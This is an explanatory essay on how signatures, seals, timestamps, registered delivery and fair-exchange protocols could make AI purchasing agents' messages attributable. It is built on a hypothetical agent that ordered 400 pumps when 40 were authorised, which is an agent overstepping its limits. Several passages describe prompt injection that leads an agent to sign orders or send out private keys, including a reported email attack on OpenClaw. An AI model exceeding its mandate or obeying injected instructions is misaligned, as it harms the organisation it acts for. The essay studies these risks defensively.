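# Registered delivery, digital signatures and service of process as models for accountable AI agent communications

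## What has to be proved about a message

People who do business at a distance need to be able to prove to a third party later what passed between them. There are legal and cryptographic tools for this. A digital signature is a value that a computer calculates from a message with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Registered delivery is a service that carries a message and issues evidence that it was sent and received. Service of process is the formal delivery of court documents, which gives a party notice of proceedings.

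People designed these tools for human senders and readers, but AI agents now do some of the sending and reading. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that sends messages or takes actions for someone without approval of each step. The term does not imply that the software is a legal agent, which is a person who can bind another person by acting within the authority given. It is an open question whether the older tools can tie an AI agent's message to a responsible party, meaning the human or organisation legally bound by it.

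### The pump order

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer owns and runs an AI purchasing agent, which orders 400 pumps from a supplier at €900 each (€360,000 in total). The manufacturer says it had authorised only 40 (€36,000). The supplier later sends a notice of default, a formal warning that the buyer has broken the contract. The AI agent reads the notice, but nobody at the manufacturer does.

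Companies already buy this way. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that Amazon was letting customers of its business software shop authorise AI agents to buy without waiting for human approval. The customer sets a budget and decides which purchases still need a person to approve them. The Amazon vice president in charge told Shao that setting those limits is the buyer's responsibility. An executive at Vanta, a compliance company, expected AI agents to take over small, frequent purchases, with a human always involved in deals of seven figures and up. The six-figure pump order falls between those two categories.

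Besides buying, AI agents were negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals by July, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists sending messages, updating files and starting transactions among the actions AI agents take through outside software. It cites a study that found 177,436 tools for AI agents in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

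If the pump dispute reached a court, the judge would have to split it into questions that call for different evidence:

1. **Who sent the order?** It could have been the manufacturer's AI agent, or an intruder posing as it.
2. **Did anyone alter it?** "40" and "400" differ by one character.
3. **When did the sender send it?** The answer matters if, say, the manufacturer had changed the AI agent's limits that morning.
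4. **Did it arrive?** The supplier plainly has the order. For the default notice, this may be the main point in dispute.
5. **Did the sender have authority?** The manufacturer says yes for 40 pumps and no for the other 360.
6. **Whom does it bind?** This turns partly on attribution, the legal step of treating a message or act as that of a particular person.

Sending, alteration, timing and arrival are events that machines can record. Authority depends on earlier permission, probably given in a different document that the supplier has never seen. Whether the order binds the manufacturer is a legal question that a log entry can't settle.

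Merchants face a shorter version of the same list. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic retailers, Birch (2026) points out that the answer to "who placed this order?" used to be simply a person. The merchant now has to ask which AI agent placed it, whom the agent was acting for, and whether they told it to buy. Birch's examples were in operation by then. Visa had announced in July 2026 purchases by AI agents across Europe with more than 30 card issuers and merchants.

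### Hashes, keys, certificates and timestamps

The cryptographic tools answer the questions about sending, alteration and timing, each of them partially.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a value of fixed length, the hash. The December 2025 draft of *Recommendation for Key Management*, from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two properties that make hash functions useful. Nobody can feasibly construct a text that produces a given hash, or find two different texts that produce the same one. So if a neutral party stores the hash of the pump order on the day it goes out, neither side can later produce a doctored version that matches. But the hash doesn't show who wrote the order, because anyone can compute it.

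A key pair links a message to its author, or at least to whoever holds the private key. The owner keeps the private key under its sole control and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Knowing the public key does not help anyone work out the private one. To sign the pump order, the manufacturer's system hashes the text and combines the hash with its private key. The supplier hashes the text it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. The check fails if even one digit has changed on the way. If it succeeds, someone with that private key signed exactly this text.

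A public key is a long number with no name attached, so it does not identify the signer. A certification authority, an organisation that others trust, checks who an applicant is and then signs a certificate linking the applicant to a public key. According to NIST's draft, strong algorithms are not enough, because security also depends on the identity documents and how well someone examined them, how trustworthy the authority is, and how carefully users generate and guard their keys.

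ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation — Part 3* (2020) defines a time-stamping service as one that gives evidence that data existed *before* a certain moment. A stamp of 10:02 on the pump order shows that the order existed by 10:02. It doesn't show when the AI agent drafted the order, which could have been a week earlier, or that anyone sent it.

A timestamp also shows that a signature was made before the signer's certificate expired or was revoked, as happens when a key leaks. This matters more in litigation, because the manufacturer's certificate may well have expired or been revoked by the time the pump case reaches a judge, and the timestamp keeps the signature usable as evidence. For that reason the standard requires the parties to use either a time-stamping service or a time-marking service, which records a hash before a given time.

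### Who has to prove what

Courts often have to decide cases with evidence missing, and the burden of proof determines which side then loses. In an ordinary civil case, the side with the burden must show that its version is more likely than not to be true. A presumption treats a fact as proved until the other side shows otherwise, so it can shift the burden to that side.

In the pump example, suppose the manufacturer claims that a thief used its key, the logs are gone, and the judge finds theft and a genuine order equally likely. The supplier loses if it has to prove that the signature is genuine, but wins that point on the same evidence if the law presumes that a signature made with a company's key is the company's own.

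Lawyers have argued about who should bear this burden since digital signatures came into commercial use. In *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, McCullagh and Caelli (2000) explain that under common law, a party relying on a disputed handwritten signature must prove that it is genuine. They read Article 13 of the model law on electronic commerce drafted by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, as reversing that rule and requiring the supposed signer to prove a forgery. Australia declined to follow Article 13, and its Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 binds the apparent sender of a message only if that person sent or authorised it.

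McCullagh and Caelli objected to the reversal on practical grounds. A witness to an ink signature watches the signing, whereas software that verifies a digital signature runs afterwards and establishes only which key made it. Malicious software can copy a private key and then erase its own traces. The victim would have little hope of proving that this had happened, and the other party would have just as little hope of proving that it had not. They therefore concluded that neither rule works unless people have good reason to trust the equipment used for signing.

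That argument holds up well, but it was about theft, and the pump case need not involve any. The key can be safe and the computer free of malware, and the order can still be one that nobody at the manufacturer wanted. The case for putting the burden of proof on the signer is also stronger here. McCullagh and Caelli accepted that tax law puts the burden on the taxpayer, who is better placed to disprove the claim. A company that runs an AI purchasing agent looks more like that taxpayer than like a home user with a virus, because it chose the software, wrote the instructions and holds whatever logs exist, while the supplier has only an order and a signature.

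### Four kinds of evidence

Engineers use the term non-repudiation for evidence that defeats a false denial of sending or receiving a message. The main reference is the international standard ISO/IEC 13888. According to its first part, *Information security — Non-repudiation — Part 1* (2020), the purpose of non-repudiation is to produce, keep and verify evidence about a claimed event so that people can resolve disputes over whether it happened. The standard specifies four main kinds of evidence. Two come from the parties and two from a delivery authority, a third party that both sides trust to carry the message.

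| Evidence of | Who normally issues it | What it shows | In the case of the default notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The sender | The message came from this sender | The supplier signs the notice |
| Submission | The delivery authority | The authority accepted the message for transmission | The carrier confirms that it took the notice in |
| Transport | The delivery authority | The authority gave the message to the intended recipient | The carrier confirms that it handed the notice to the manufacturer's system |
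| Delivery | The recipient | The recipient received the message | The manufacturer's AI agent signs an acknowledgement |

Each piece of evidence, which the standard calls a token, is a small signed record. It includes identifiers for the sender and recipient, the type of evidence, the time of the event, the time the evidence was generated, and an "imprint" of the message, which is either the full text or its hash. The imprint is the big improvement on paper because it ties the token to one text, whereas a postal receipt proves only that an envelope arrived, and the recipient can still say it was empty.

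AI agents complicate the delivery token. McCullagh and Caelli quote a draft ISO guideline under which delivery means both that the recipient received the message and that the recipient recognised its content. The current standard still lists receipt and knowledge as separate services. With a human reader, the gap between the two is usually small. The pump manufacturer's AI agent opened the notice, processed its text and perhaps signed for it. If the recipient is the software, it arguably recognised the content. If the recipient is the company, the token shows only that the company's software handled the text, and whether the company recognised the content depends on legal rules about whose knowledge counts.

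Someone also has to plan for the evidence in advance. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) divides a complete non-repudiation service into six phases. A party requests evidence, the parties generate it as the act takes place, and then they transfer, verify and retain it. The sixth phase, resolving a dispute, occurs only if someone denies the act. Because the request comes before the act, a supplier who first thinks about proof when the manufacturer refuses to pay is too late to request it. ISO/IEC 13888 covers the phases from generation to verification and expressly excludes arbitrating disputes.

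### Non-repudiation and being bound

The term "non-repudiation" overstates what the technology can do. A legal commentary on Slaw, a Canadian website, calls it "a dangerous term", and the official definitions suggest why. NIST's glossary lists about a dozen, including "the inability to deny responsibility for performing a specific act" and a service that helps a third party determine whether a given entity actually signed a message. The second is far more modest, and it is the one that matches what the mathematics can do. The definition in the current US signature standard treats whoever possesses the private key as the signatory, which is wrong if the key has been stolen.

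Shirey, more careful than most, says that a non-repudiation service provides evidence for use in a dispute over a repudiated message, but does not prevent the repudiation. Shirey also separates the technical question of whether a particular private key made a signature from the legal question of how well someone can establish who possessed or controlled that key. The distinction helps, but even the legal question covers only control of the key. A court deciding whether the manufacturer owes €360,000 must also consider whether the AI agent had authority to order 400 pumps, or whether the supplier was entitled to assume it did.

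The manufacturer could therefore concede that its AI agent sent the order, the signature is valid, the text is intact and the time is right, but still deny that the order for 400 binds it, because it had allowed only 40. The cryptographic evidence does not contradict that defence. Conversely, people make binding contracts by telephone every day without a signature, and a supplier with no tokens might still win on the emails and the conduct of the parties.

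Surapani and colleagues identify the same gap from an engineering perspective. They write that knowing which AI agent made a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for a particular human or task. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards, but they found few documented deployments that reliably manage all three. A signature on the pump order helps mainly with tracing, and only if the trail leads beyond the software. As Birch observes, AI agents have no money, rights or liabilities, so the supplier needs evidence that leads to the company behind the key.

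## Signatures and seals: tying a message to a key and a key to a person

When the pump order arrives, the supplier's system has to connect the text to a key, and the key to a name, before the signature is much use as evidence. It makes the first connection mathematically and relies on institutions for the second. The law then gives the signature legal effects, but some of these depend on who controlled the key, which is hard to determine when an AI agent signs.

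### Signing and checking an order

A toy example shows the arithmetic of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes. The manufacturer picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. Its public key is the pair (3, 33) and its private key is 7. The keys work as a pair because the public key's 3 times the private key's 7 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.

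Suppose the order for 400 pumps hashes to 4. To sign it, the manufacturer's system raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The supplier's system raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the text it received. If someone had changed 400 to 40 on the way, the text would hash to something else, say 9, and the check would fail.

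A forger needs the 7, and anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work it out. Real RSA keys use products of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can split in a practical time. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing.)

A successful check therefore proves that someone used this private key on this hash. Anyone relying on the signature must also assume that the key was secret and that the software hashed the right text. A signing device that receives only a hash cannot distinguish an order for 40 pumps from an order for 400. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), or eIDAS, requires certification of the devices that make the strongest signatures, but the certification covers only the hardware and system software that protect the key, not the application that prepares the document. If an AI agent writes the order and submits it for signing, the agent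 is part of that application.

The supplier's system next checks the name in the manufacturer's certificate by verifying the certification authority's signature on it. If the system does not already trust that authority, it checks the certificate that a higher authority issued to the first one, and so on up the chain until it reaches one it trusts. In the EU, the chain leads to a public, machine-readable list of qualified trust service providers, which each member state publishes for the providers it supervises. A trust service provider is an organization that issues certificates, timestamps or delivery evidence, and "qualified" means that it meets the strictest EU requirements. Before issuing a qualified certificate, the provider must verify the applicant's identity, for example in person or through an official electronic ID of the highest grade. The chain proves that a supervised provider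 linked this name to this key, but the supplier must still trust that the provider did its job properly. The chain does not show what the key's holder was allowed to buy.

The supplier's system also checks whether the provider has revoked the certificate. Under eIDAS as amended in 2024, a qualified provider that revokes a certificate must publish the revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request, and the revocation takes effect on publication (Osborne Clarke, *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus*, 2025). The supplier may also be working from old data, because Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1945 accepts status information on the signer's certificate that is up to 24 hours old (reproduced by iGrant.io, *eIDAS*).

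Suppose the manufacturer discovers at 9:00 on Monday that someone has stolen its key, and asks for revocation at once. The provider may publish the revocation as late as 9:00 on Tuesday, and a supplier using day-old data may not find out until 9:00 on Wednesday. The thief's orders could pass the check for up to 48 hours, plus however long the theft went unnoticed. Few people sign many contracts in two days, but software with a stolen key could send thousands of orders.

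The last check is the timestamp, which shows whether the certificate was still valid at signing. A thief who backdates an order to last week cannot get a matching timestamp from an independent provider. A qualified timestamp must use an accurate clock linked to Coordinated Universal Time and carry the provider's signature or seal, or an equivalent, so the supplier is trusting the provider's clock and key.

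If an order fails one of these technical checks, the result under the 2025 implementing regulation is "indeterminate", meaning that the order does not count as carrying a qualified signature or seal. The order may still be genuine, and the supplier can still put it before a court as evidence.

### The three levels in EU law

eIDAS covers electronic signatures, which only humans can make, and electronic seals, the counterpart for organisations. Both come in three levels. Lawyers usually call the lowest "simple", a word that does not appear in the regulation's definitions.

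| Level | What it requires | Effect of a signature (Article 25) | Effect of a seal (Article 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Electronic data that a person uses to sign, or that an organisation attaches to show origin and integrity | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified level | The same |
| Advanced | A unique link to the signer or organisation, the ability to identify them, control of the key, and detection of later changes | The same as simple | The same as simple |
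| Qualified | All of the above, plus a qualified certificate and a certified signing device | Equivalent to a handwritten signature | The court presumes that the data are intact and the stated origin is correct |

Under Article 25, an advanced signature has the same legal status as a name typed at the foot of an email. In practice it is stronger evidence, because a judge will find it much harder to believe that someone altered or forged it.

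A qualified signature is equivalent to a handwritten one, but national law decides what a handwritten signature proves. The presumption for qualified seals comes from EU law itself, and member states must recognise qualified seals from one another. In the pump order, if the manufacturer alleges theft and the evidence is evenly balanced, the presumption attached to a qualified seal means the supplier prevails on where the order came from. Under Article 41, qualified timestamps carry a similar presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data intact.

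None of this makes the order binding, because eIDAS does not affect the law on the conclusion and validity of contracts. The manufacturer can still argue in its defence that it had authorised only 40, despite the presumption.

### American law has no levels

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, chapter 96 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2023), forbids denying a signature or contract legal effect solely because it is electronic. It defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to or associates with a record, intending to sign it. Typed names and digital signatures both qualify and have the same status.

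The Act also limits state law. A state can adopt the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute with much the same rules. If it writes its own rules instead, it may not give greater legal status to a specific technology or technical specification, except in its own purchasing. That probably prevents a state from copying the EU's qualified level. eIDAS is also meant to be technology-neutral, but qualified status depends on certified devices and detailed technical standards.

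Under UETA, whether something counts as a signature depends on intent. According to the official comments, a voice on an answering machine can be a signature if the speaker meant it as one. A person may also use a private key only to gain access, without intending to sign anything. AI agents may use keys in this way, to log in to services or to show which software they are. A cryptographically valid signature that an agent's software produces during a login may therefore not be a legal signature.

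UETA also gives no presumption to "security procedures", its term for methods ranging from public-key cryptography to a confirming telephone call. A stronger procedure only provides stronger evidence. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws accepted that such a procedure might be the best way to convince a court, and might even be necessary to defeat a claim that a hacker intervened. An American supplier with a flawless digital signature therefore has strong evidence but no presumption, roughly the same position as a European supplier with an advanced signature.

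Both American texts provide for contracts made by software. Under E-SIGN, a contract does not fail just because an "electronic agent" took part, so long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. In one of UETA's examples, which is close to the pump case, a person programs a computer to order goods when stock data fall within certain parameters, and the computer issues a purchase order with that person's name on it. Under the comments, both the order and the signature are that person's own. Presumably the person forms the intent to sign when programming the computer, since nobody looks at the individual order. The example does not cover a machine that orders ten times what its owner wanted, and rules on the validity of signatures were not meant to settle who is bound in that case.

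### Who signs when software holds the key

Under eIDAS, an AI agent cannot sign or seal anything in its own right, because a signatory must be a natural person (a human) and the creator of a seal must be a legal person (such as a company). The purchasing agent can therefore apply only an employee's signature or the manufacturer's seal to an order.

Suppose the head of purchasing obtains a certificate in their own name and gives the AI agent access to the key. For an advanced signature, Article 26 requires a key that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use "under his sole ...". The text is about what the signatory *can* do with the key and does not mention approving each document. On a generous reading, the AI agent is therefore just a tool the signatory uses to sign, as long as no other person has access to the key.

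The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, support a stricter reading. They allow a third party to look after the signing device only if the signatory keeps sole control over the *use* of the key. A provider that chose for itself when to sign would plainly fail that test, and the AI agent chooses both when to sign and what to sign. The best argument for the generous reading is that the agent is not another person. But other people can steer it through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. It is difficult to have a high level of confidence in sole control of a key when a stranger's email might trigger its use, so the stricter reading seems better.

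The head of purchasing could satisfy the requirement by approving every order on a phone before the key works. This is sensible for large orders, but having a human approve each signature removes much of the point of using an AI agent.

Validation software cannot detect the problem. Article 32 makes sole control at the time of signing one of the conditions for a valid qualified signature, but the software can check only numbers, certificates and dates. The article deals with this by presuming that a signature meets all the conditions when the validation follows the official standards, so the supplier could receive a positive result for an order that no human had looked at.

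For an advanced seal, the European Union requires only that the organisation can use the key "under its control". Omitting "sole" makes sense because a company can act only through people and machines. The recitals describe seals as evidence that a document came from an organisation, and add that an organisation can use them to authenticate its software code and servers, which is already close to automated sending. The certificate names the manufacturer, which is also the party the supplier wants to pursue. The seal therefore does not imply that the head of purchasing read the order, and the certificate does not need replacing when that person leaves.

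A seal can still be traced to a person, because the provider must be able to identify who represented the company when it obtained the certificate, if national court proceedings require it. But that person may have filled in the forms two years earlier and know nothing about the pumps.

Where a law demands a signature, a seal may not be enough. The recitals allow a representative's qualified signature in place of a qualified seal, but contain no rule allowing the reverse. The word "control" in Article 36 could also cause trouble. A manufacturer whose AI agent was following a stranger's instructions might argue that the key was outside its control at that moment, so the order never carried a valid seal and the presumption does not apply. It would be odd if a weakness in a company's own system let it escape the presumption, but Article 36 does not expressly exclude the argument.

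### Where to keep the key

With a seal, the key belongs to the manufacturer, which still has to decide where to keep it and should plan for two threats. The first is a thief who breaks into the computer to steal the key, or at least to make signatures with it. The second is an AI agent that still runs at the manufacturer with its normal access but has been manipulated into following an outsider's instructions.

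| Where the key is | What a thief on the AI agent's computer could still do | What a manipulated AI agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI agent's own files or memory | Copy the key and sign anything from anywhere until the revocation reaches suppliers | Sign anything, and send the key to an outsider |
| In a separate signing component | Request signatures during the break-in, and copy the key if the component's protection fails too | Request a signature on anything the component accepts |
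| In a hardware module | Request signatures during the break-in, but not copy the key | The same |
| With a remote signing provider | Steal the login and request signatures from elsewhere until someone blocks it | The same |

The first arrangement, in which the AI agent can read the private key, is the most common and the worst. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes private keys stored in configuration files, standard folders or memory, where every tool the agent can call has the same permission to read them as the agent. An attacker using prompt injection then only has to get the agent to read a file and send out its contents. In early 2026, an attack using instructions in an email extracted private keys this way from OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, in under five minutes. OpenClaw's own security policy labels the AI agent "not a trusted principal",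 which is a good reason not to let the agent read the private key for a company's seal.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of protocols, moves the key into a separate program called the kernel, which generates the key and does all the signing. The AI agent's own software gets only a handle, which it can use to request a signature but not to read the key. A central registry then signs an identity card for the agent, covering its identifier, its public key and the most it may ever be permitted to do. The card also links the agent to its developer, its code, the context in which it runs and the human who operates it.

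How much protection this gives depends on where the kernel keeps the key. Zou and colleagues offer three options: a file that only one user account can read, for development and testing; the operating system's keychain; and, for high-assurance uses, a sealed-off area of the processor. They maintain that the key never leaves its protected boundary in any of the three. That seems optimistic for the file, because if the AI agent's tools run under the same user account as the kernel, they can read it, and the key is no safer than OpenClaw's.

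The link from the key to a person is also weaker than in the EU system. InterSAGE verifies the operator through a Google, GitHub or similar login, which shows who controls an account. To issue a qualified certificate, a supervised provider must check the legal identity of the person or company. A supplier with €360,000 at stake would want that legal identity check.

Zou and colleagues conclude that an AI agent cannot repudiate a signed action without claiming that someone compromised the kernel. But their security analysis assumes an attacker who can control the agent's logic and make any request, but cannot extract the key or break the signing interface. Such an attacker doesn't need the key, because the kernel will sign anything within the agent's permissions. The manufacturer can therefore accept that the kernel worked perfectly and still say that an outsider tricked its AI agent, a case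 InterSAGE expressly leaves out of scope. InterSAGE is also a positioning paper that leaves formal verification, performance measurements and trial attacks for later, so even its narrower claims are so far supported only by argument.

Hardware gives firmer protection against copying. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* describes a module that generates the key internally and returns only finished signatures, so the key never enters the computer's ordinary memory and no prompt injection can extract it. The strongest guarantee applies only to keys the module generated, since an imported key has already existed somewhere else. This design largely answers McCullagh and Caelli's worry that malware could copy a key and then erase its traces, although malware can still request a signature and erase the traces of the request.

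A remote provider keeps the key off the manufacturer's premises. Under the amended eIDAS, only a qualified provider may manage keys remotely for qualified signatures and seals. It may copy the keys only for backup, with the same level of security and no more copies than continuity of service requires. The weak point is then the login that the AI agent uses to request signatures. A stolen login is less dangerous than a stolen key because the provider can block it without waiting for every supplier to learn of a revocation. The provider can also log requests in a record that neither a thief nor the manufacturer can edit.

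How a company stores its key also limits the legal level its seal can reach. A qualified seal requires a certified device, either on the manufacturer's premises or at a remote provider, so a key in a configuration file cannot produce one. A company that wants its AI agent's orders to carry the EU presumption therefore has to pay for better key storage anyway.

Even the best key custody would not have stopped the order for 400 pumps, because the AI agent requested the signature in the normal way. To stop it, the signing component would have had to check the quantity against a limit of 40 before using the key. InterSAGE's kernel checks permissions, but these cover broad classes of action, such as reading files or fetching data from the network, so orders for 40 and 400 pumps need the same permissions. A quantity limit has to come from somewhere else, such as a signed mandate stating what the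 AI agent may buy.

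## Why proof of receipt needs a third party

The supplier's signature on the default notice proves who wrote it. To prove that the manufacturer received it, the supplier needs a signed receipt. But once the manufacturer's AI agent has read the notice and found bad news, the manufacturer has little reason to sign. If the supplier asks for the receipt first, the manufacturer would be signing for a text it hasn't seen, and the supplier could keep the receipt and send nothing.

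Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. An exchange is fair if either both sides get what they wanted or neither gets anything useful. Here, the manufacturer should get the notice and proof of its origin only if the supplier gets proof of receipt. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner distinguish strong fairness, which the protocol itself guarantees, from weak fairness, which gives the cheated side proof of its own good behaviour to use in court. They consider weak fairness a poor substitute, because lawsuits are expensive and few countries have settled what form such proof must take.

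An exchange should also be timely, meaning that either side can end it without the other's help. Torabi Dashti and Mauw's *Fair Exchange* gives the example of a seller who signs a letter that transfers a property to the buyer once the buyer countersigns and so promises to pay. This is fair, because the buyer can't take the property without owing the price. But the buyer can wait years to countersign, and meanwhile the seller can't sell to anyone else or know who owns the property.

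### The Zhou–Gollmann protocol

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, split the message into an encrypted text and the key that unlocks it. The recipient signs for the locked text, and a third party releases the key. For the default notice, the steps are:

1. The supplier encrypts the notice and sends the locked text to the manufacturer, with a unique label for this exchange and a signature covering both. The signature is the proof of origin.
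2. The manufacturer signs a receipt covering the label and the locked text, which it can't yet read.
3. The supplier sends the key to the third party, with a signature linking the key to the label.
4. The third party publishes the key with a signed confirmation that names both companies and the label. The manufacturer fetches them and unlocks the notice.
5. The supplier fetches the same confirmation.

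To prove receipt, the supplier gives a judge the notice, the locked text, the key, the label, the receipt and the confirmation. The judge checks the two signatures and checks that the key turns the locked text into the notice. The manufacturer can prove origin in the same way, using the supplier's signature instead of the receipt. The receipt must cover the locked text as well as the label. Otherwise the supplier could lock a different notice with the same key, reuse the label, and claim that the manufacturer had signed for the different notice.

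| The exchange stops after | The supplier holds | The manufacturer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | No evidence | A text it can't read, and a proof of origin that is incomplete without the confirmation |
| Step 2 | A receipt that is incomplete without the confirmation | The same as after step 1 |
| Step 3 | The receipt, and access to the confirmation | The locked text and proof of origin, and access to the key and confirmation |
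| Step 4 | The same as after step 3 | The readable notice and complete proof of origin |
| Step 5 | Complete proof of receipt | The same as after step 4 |

Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, checked this reasoning with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their model allows any number of participants, who can abandon an exchange at any point, and a spy who reads the traffic and uses stolen signing keys. Assuming the third party is honest, they proved that whenever one side holds the confirmation, the other side can get it too and already has the matching signature from step 1 or 2.

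The supplier's proof of "receipt" is slightly weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the manufacturer held the locked text and could have fetched the key. If the supplier fetches the confirmation before the manufacturer does, the proof is complete before anyone at the manufacturer, human or software, has been able to read the notice.

The original protocol also fails on timeliness, because it sets no limit on how long the manufacturer must wait after step 2 for the supplier to lodge the key. *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol* (Kim, Park and Baek) describes how a sender could exploit this. If the manufacturer gives up after a month and deletes the locked text, the supplier can then lodge the key and obtain complete proof that the manufacturer received a notice it can no longer read.

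A deadline of, say, 17:00 for the key doesn't fully solve this, because the supplier could lodge the key at 16:59 and disrupt the manufacturer's connection until the third party takes the key down. Kim and colleagues therefore let the recipient write an earlier cut-off into the receipt. If the manufacturer chooses 16:00, the receipt is void unless the key is published by then, which leaves the manufacturer at least an hour to fetch it. This requires all three parties' clocks to agree. Kim and colleagues also noticed that anyone who intercepts the locked text can read it once the key is public, so in their version the third party publishes a value that only the recipient can turn into the key.

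No version can make the manufacturer answer step 1. If the manufacturer ignores the locked notice, neither side gains anything, which is fair by definition but bad for the supplier. Fair exchange suits people who both want to trade, but the recipient of a default notice may prefer not to receive it. The supplier then needs a carrier that can itself testify that it handed the notice over. Regulated registered delivery services play this role in EU law.

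### Why two parties can't manage alone

In 1980, Even and Yacobi showed that no protocol can guarantee fairness without a third party. Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer exchange a fixed sequence of messages, after which one can prove receipt and the other can read the notice. At the start, neither has what it wants. Each message gives new information only to the side that receives it, so they can't both reach their goal on the same message. Whichever side gets there first can stop replying and leave the other without what it needs. Cutting the notice and the receipt into smaller pieces doesn't help, because one piece still has to complete the set.

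This argument assumes that a party might cheat, but it holds even if every message arrives intact and on time. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for networks with prompt delivery, where fair exchange has no solution unless the participants can identify in advance at least one process they all trust.

Pagnia and Gärtner reached the same conclusion in 1999 without assuming that anyone cheats. In their setting, a computer may crash, and messages always arrive eventually but can take any length of time. A supplier waiting for a receipt can't tell whether the manufacturer's system is slow or has crashed, so it may wait forever or give up after the manufacturer has already completed its side. They proved their result by showing that two computers with a fair exchange protocol could use it to reach consensus, which means agreeing on a single value despite a crash. Researchers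 had already proved in 1985 that no fixed procedure guarantees consensus on such a network.

Software that detects crashes can change this second result. Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008), in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*, showed that some crash detectors make fair exchange possible but not consensus, while others do the reverse. Crash detection could help the supplier if the manufacturer's server had failed, but not if the server was running normally and withholding the receipt.

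Lost messages are a separate obstacle, even when both parties are honest. The manufacturer can't be sure its receipt arrived unless the supplier acknowledges it, the supplier can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived, and so on without end. A third party therefore helps only if messages to and from it eventually get through. Torabi Dashti and Mauw think this assumption is reasonable because people who can't connect over a computer network can use the post instead, which is far slower but reliable and well protected by law.

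### Calling the third party only in a dispute

In the 1996 protocol, the third party handles a key for every message, even when both sides follow the protocol. In *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (1997), Zhou and Gollmann proposed a variant that involves the third party only if one side can't get its evidence from the other. Researchers call such protocols optimistic. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner added a way for either side to end the exchange at any time by contacting the third party, so fairness no longer depends on choosing the right time-out.

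Zhou, Deng and Bao (2000), in *Some Remarks on a Fair Exchange Protocol*, describe the version for certified mail. It takes four messages:

1. The supplier sends the notice in a form that only the third party can decrypt, with a hash of the text and a signature.
2. The manufacturer signs a conditional receipt, which includes the hash of a secret number.
3. The supplier sends the readable notice.
4. The manufacturer reveals the secret number, which completes the receipt.

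If the manufacturer stops responding after message 3, the supplier shows the third party the earlier messages and gets a signed statement that counts as a receipt. If the supplier stops responding after message 2, the third party decrypts the notice for the manufacturer. If message 2 never comes, the supplier can ask the third party to cancel. The third party must record each decision so that it doesn't cancel an exchange for one side and later complete it for the other. Torabi Dashti and Mauw point out that it has to keep these records more or less indefinitely.

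The details are easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the manufacturer could take message 1 to the third party and have the notice decrypted without sending message 2 to the supplier. The supplier, having heard nothing, would ask to cancel. The third party would reply that the exchange was complete and that the supplier should request its receipt, but the request required a copy of message 2. The manufacturer would then have the notice while the supplier had no receipt, which the protocol was meant to prevent. In the repaired version, the third party gives the supplier the receipt that the manufacturer lodged. Zhou and colleagues also proposed a variant in which the third party decrypts only a short key, so it never sees the notice and its work doesn't grow with the length of the text.

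### Hiding which message is the last

Markowitch and Roggeman's protocol uses no third party and accepts a small chance of cheating. The cheat in Even and Yacobi's argument has to know when to stop, so the supplier hides that moment by splitting the notice into a secret, random number of pieces that are useless until the last one arrives. The manufacturer must acknowledge each piece before it has time to test whether the notice is complete. It can cheat only by withholding an acknowledgement and hoping that the piece it has just received was the last.

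In *Non-Repudiation Protocol*, a case study for PRISM, a tool that calculates such probabilities, every piece has the same chance, p, of being the last. The manufacturer's best chance of cheating successfully is also p, and waiting for a later piece doesn't improve it. Halving that risk doubles the average number of pieces. With p at 0.1, cheating succeeds one time in ten and an exchange takes ten pieces on average, while lowering p to 0.01 cuts the risk to one in a hundred and raises the average to a hundred pieces.

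The one-in-a-hundred risk grows with each retry, even if it sounds acceptable for a single notice. A supplier whose exchange breaks off will probably try again, and software may do so automatically. If the supplier sends the same notice 100 times and the manufacturer gambles on the first piece each time, the chance that the manufacturer reads it at least once without completing a receipt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The supplier would have to limit its retries and treat repeated failures as a sign of bad faith.

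The deadline for acknowledgements is a bigger weakness. PRISM also modelled a recipient with a shortcut that tests for completeness before the deadline and works a quarter of the time. This recipient can test every piece and still acknowledge on time if the test fails. It has roughly a one in four chance of recognising the last piece when it arrives, however small p is. The supplier therefore has to know how fast the manufacturer's computers are, which is hard to find out about an AI agent running in a data centre.

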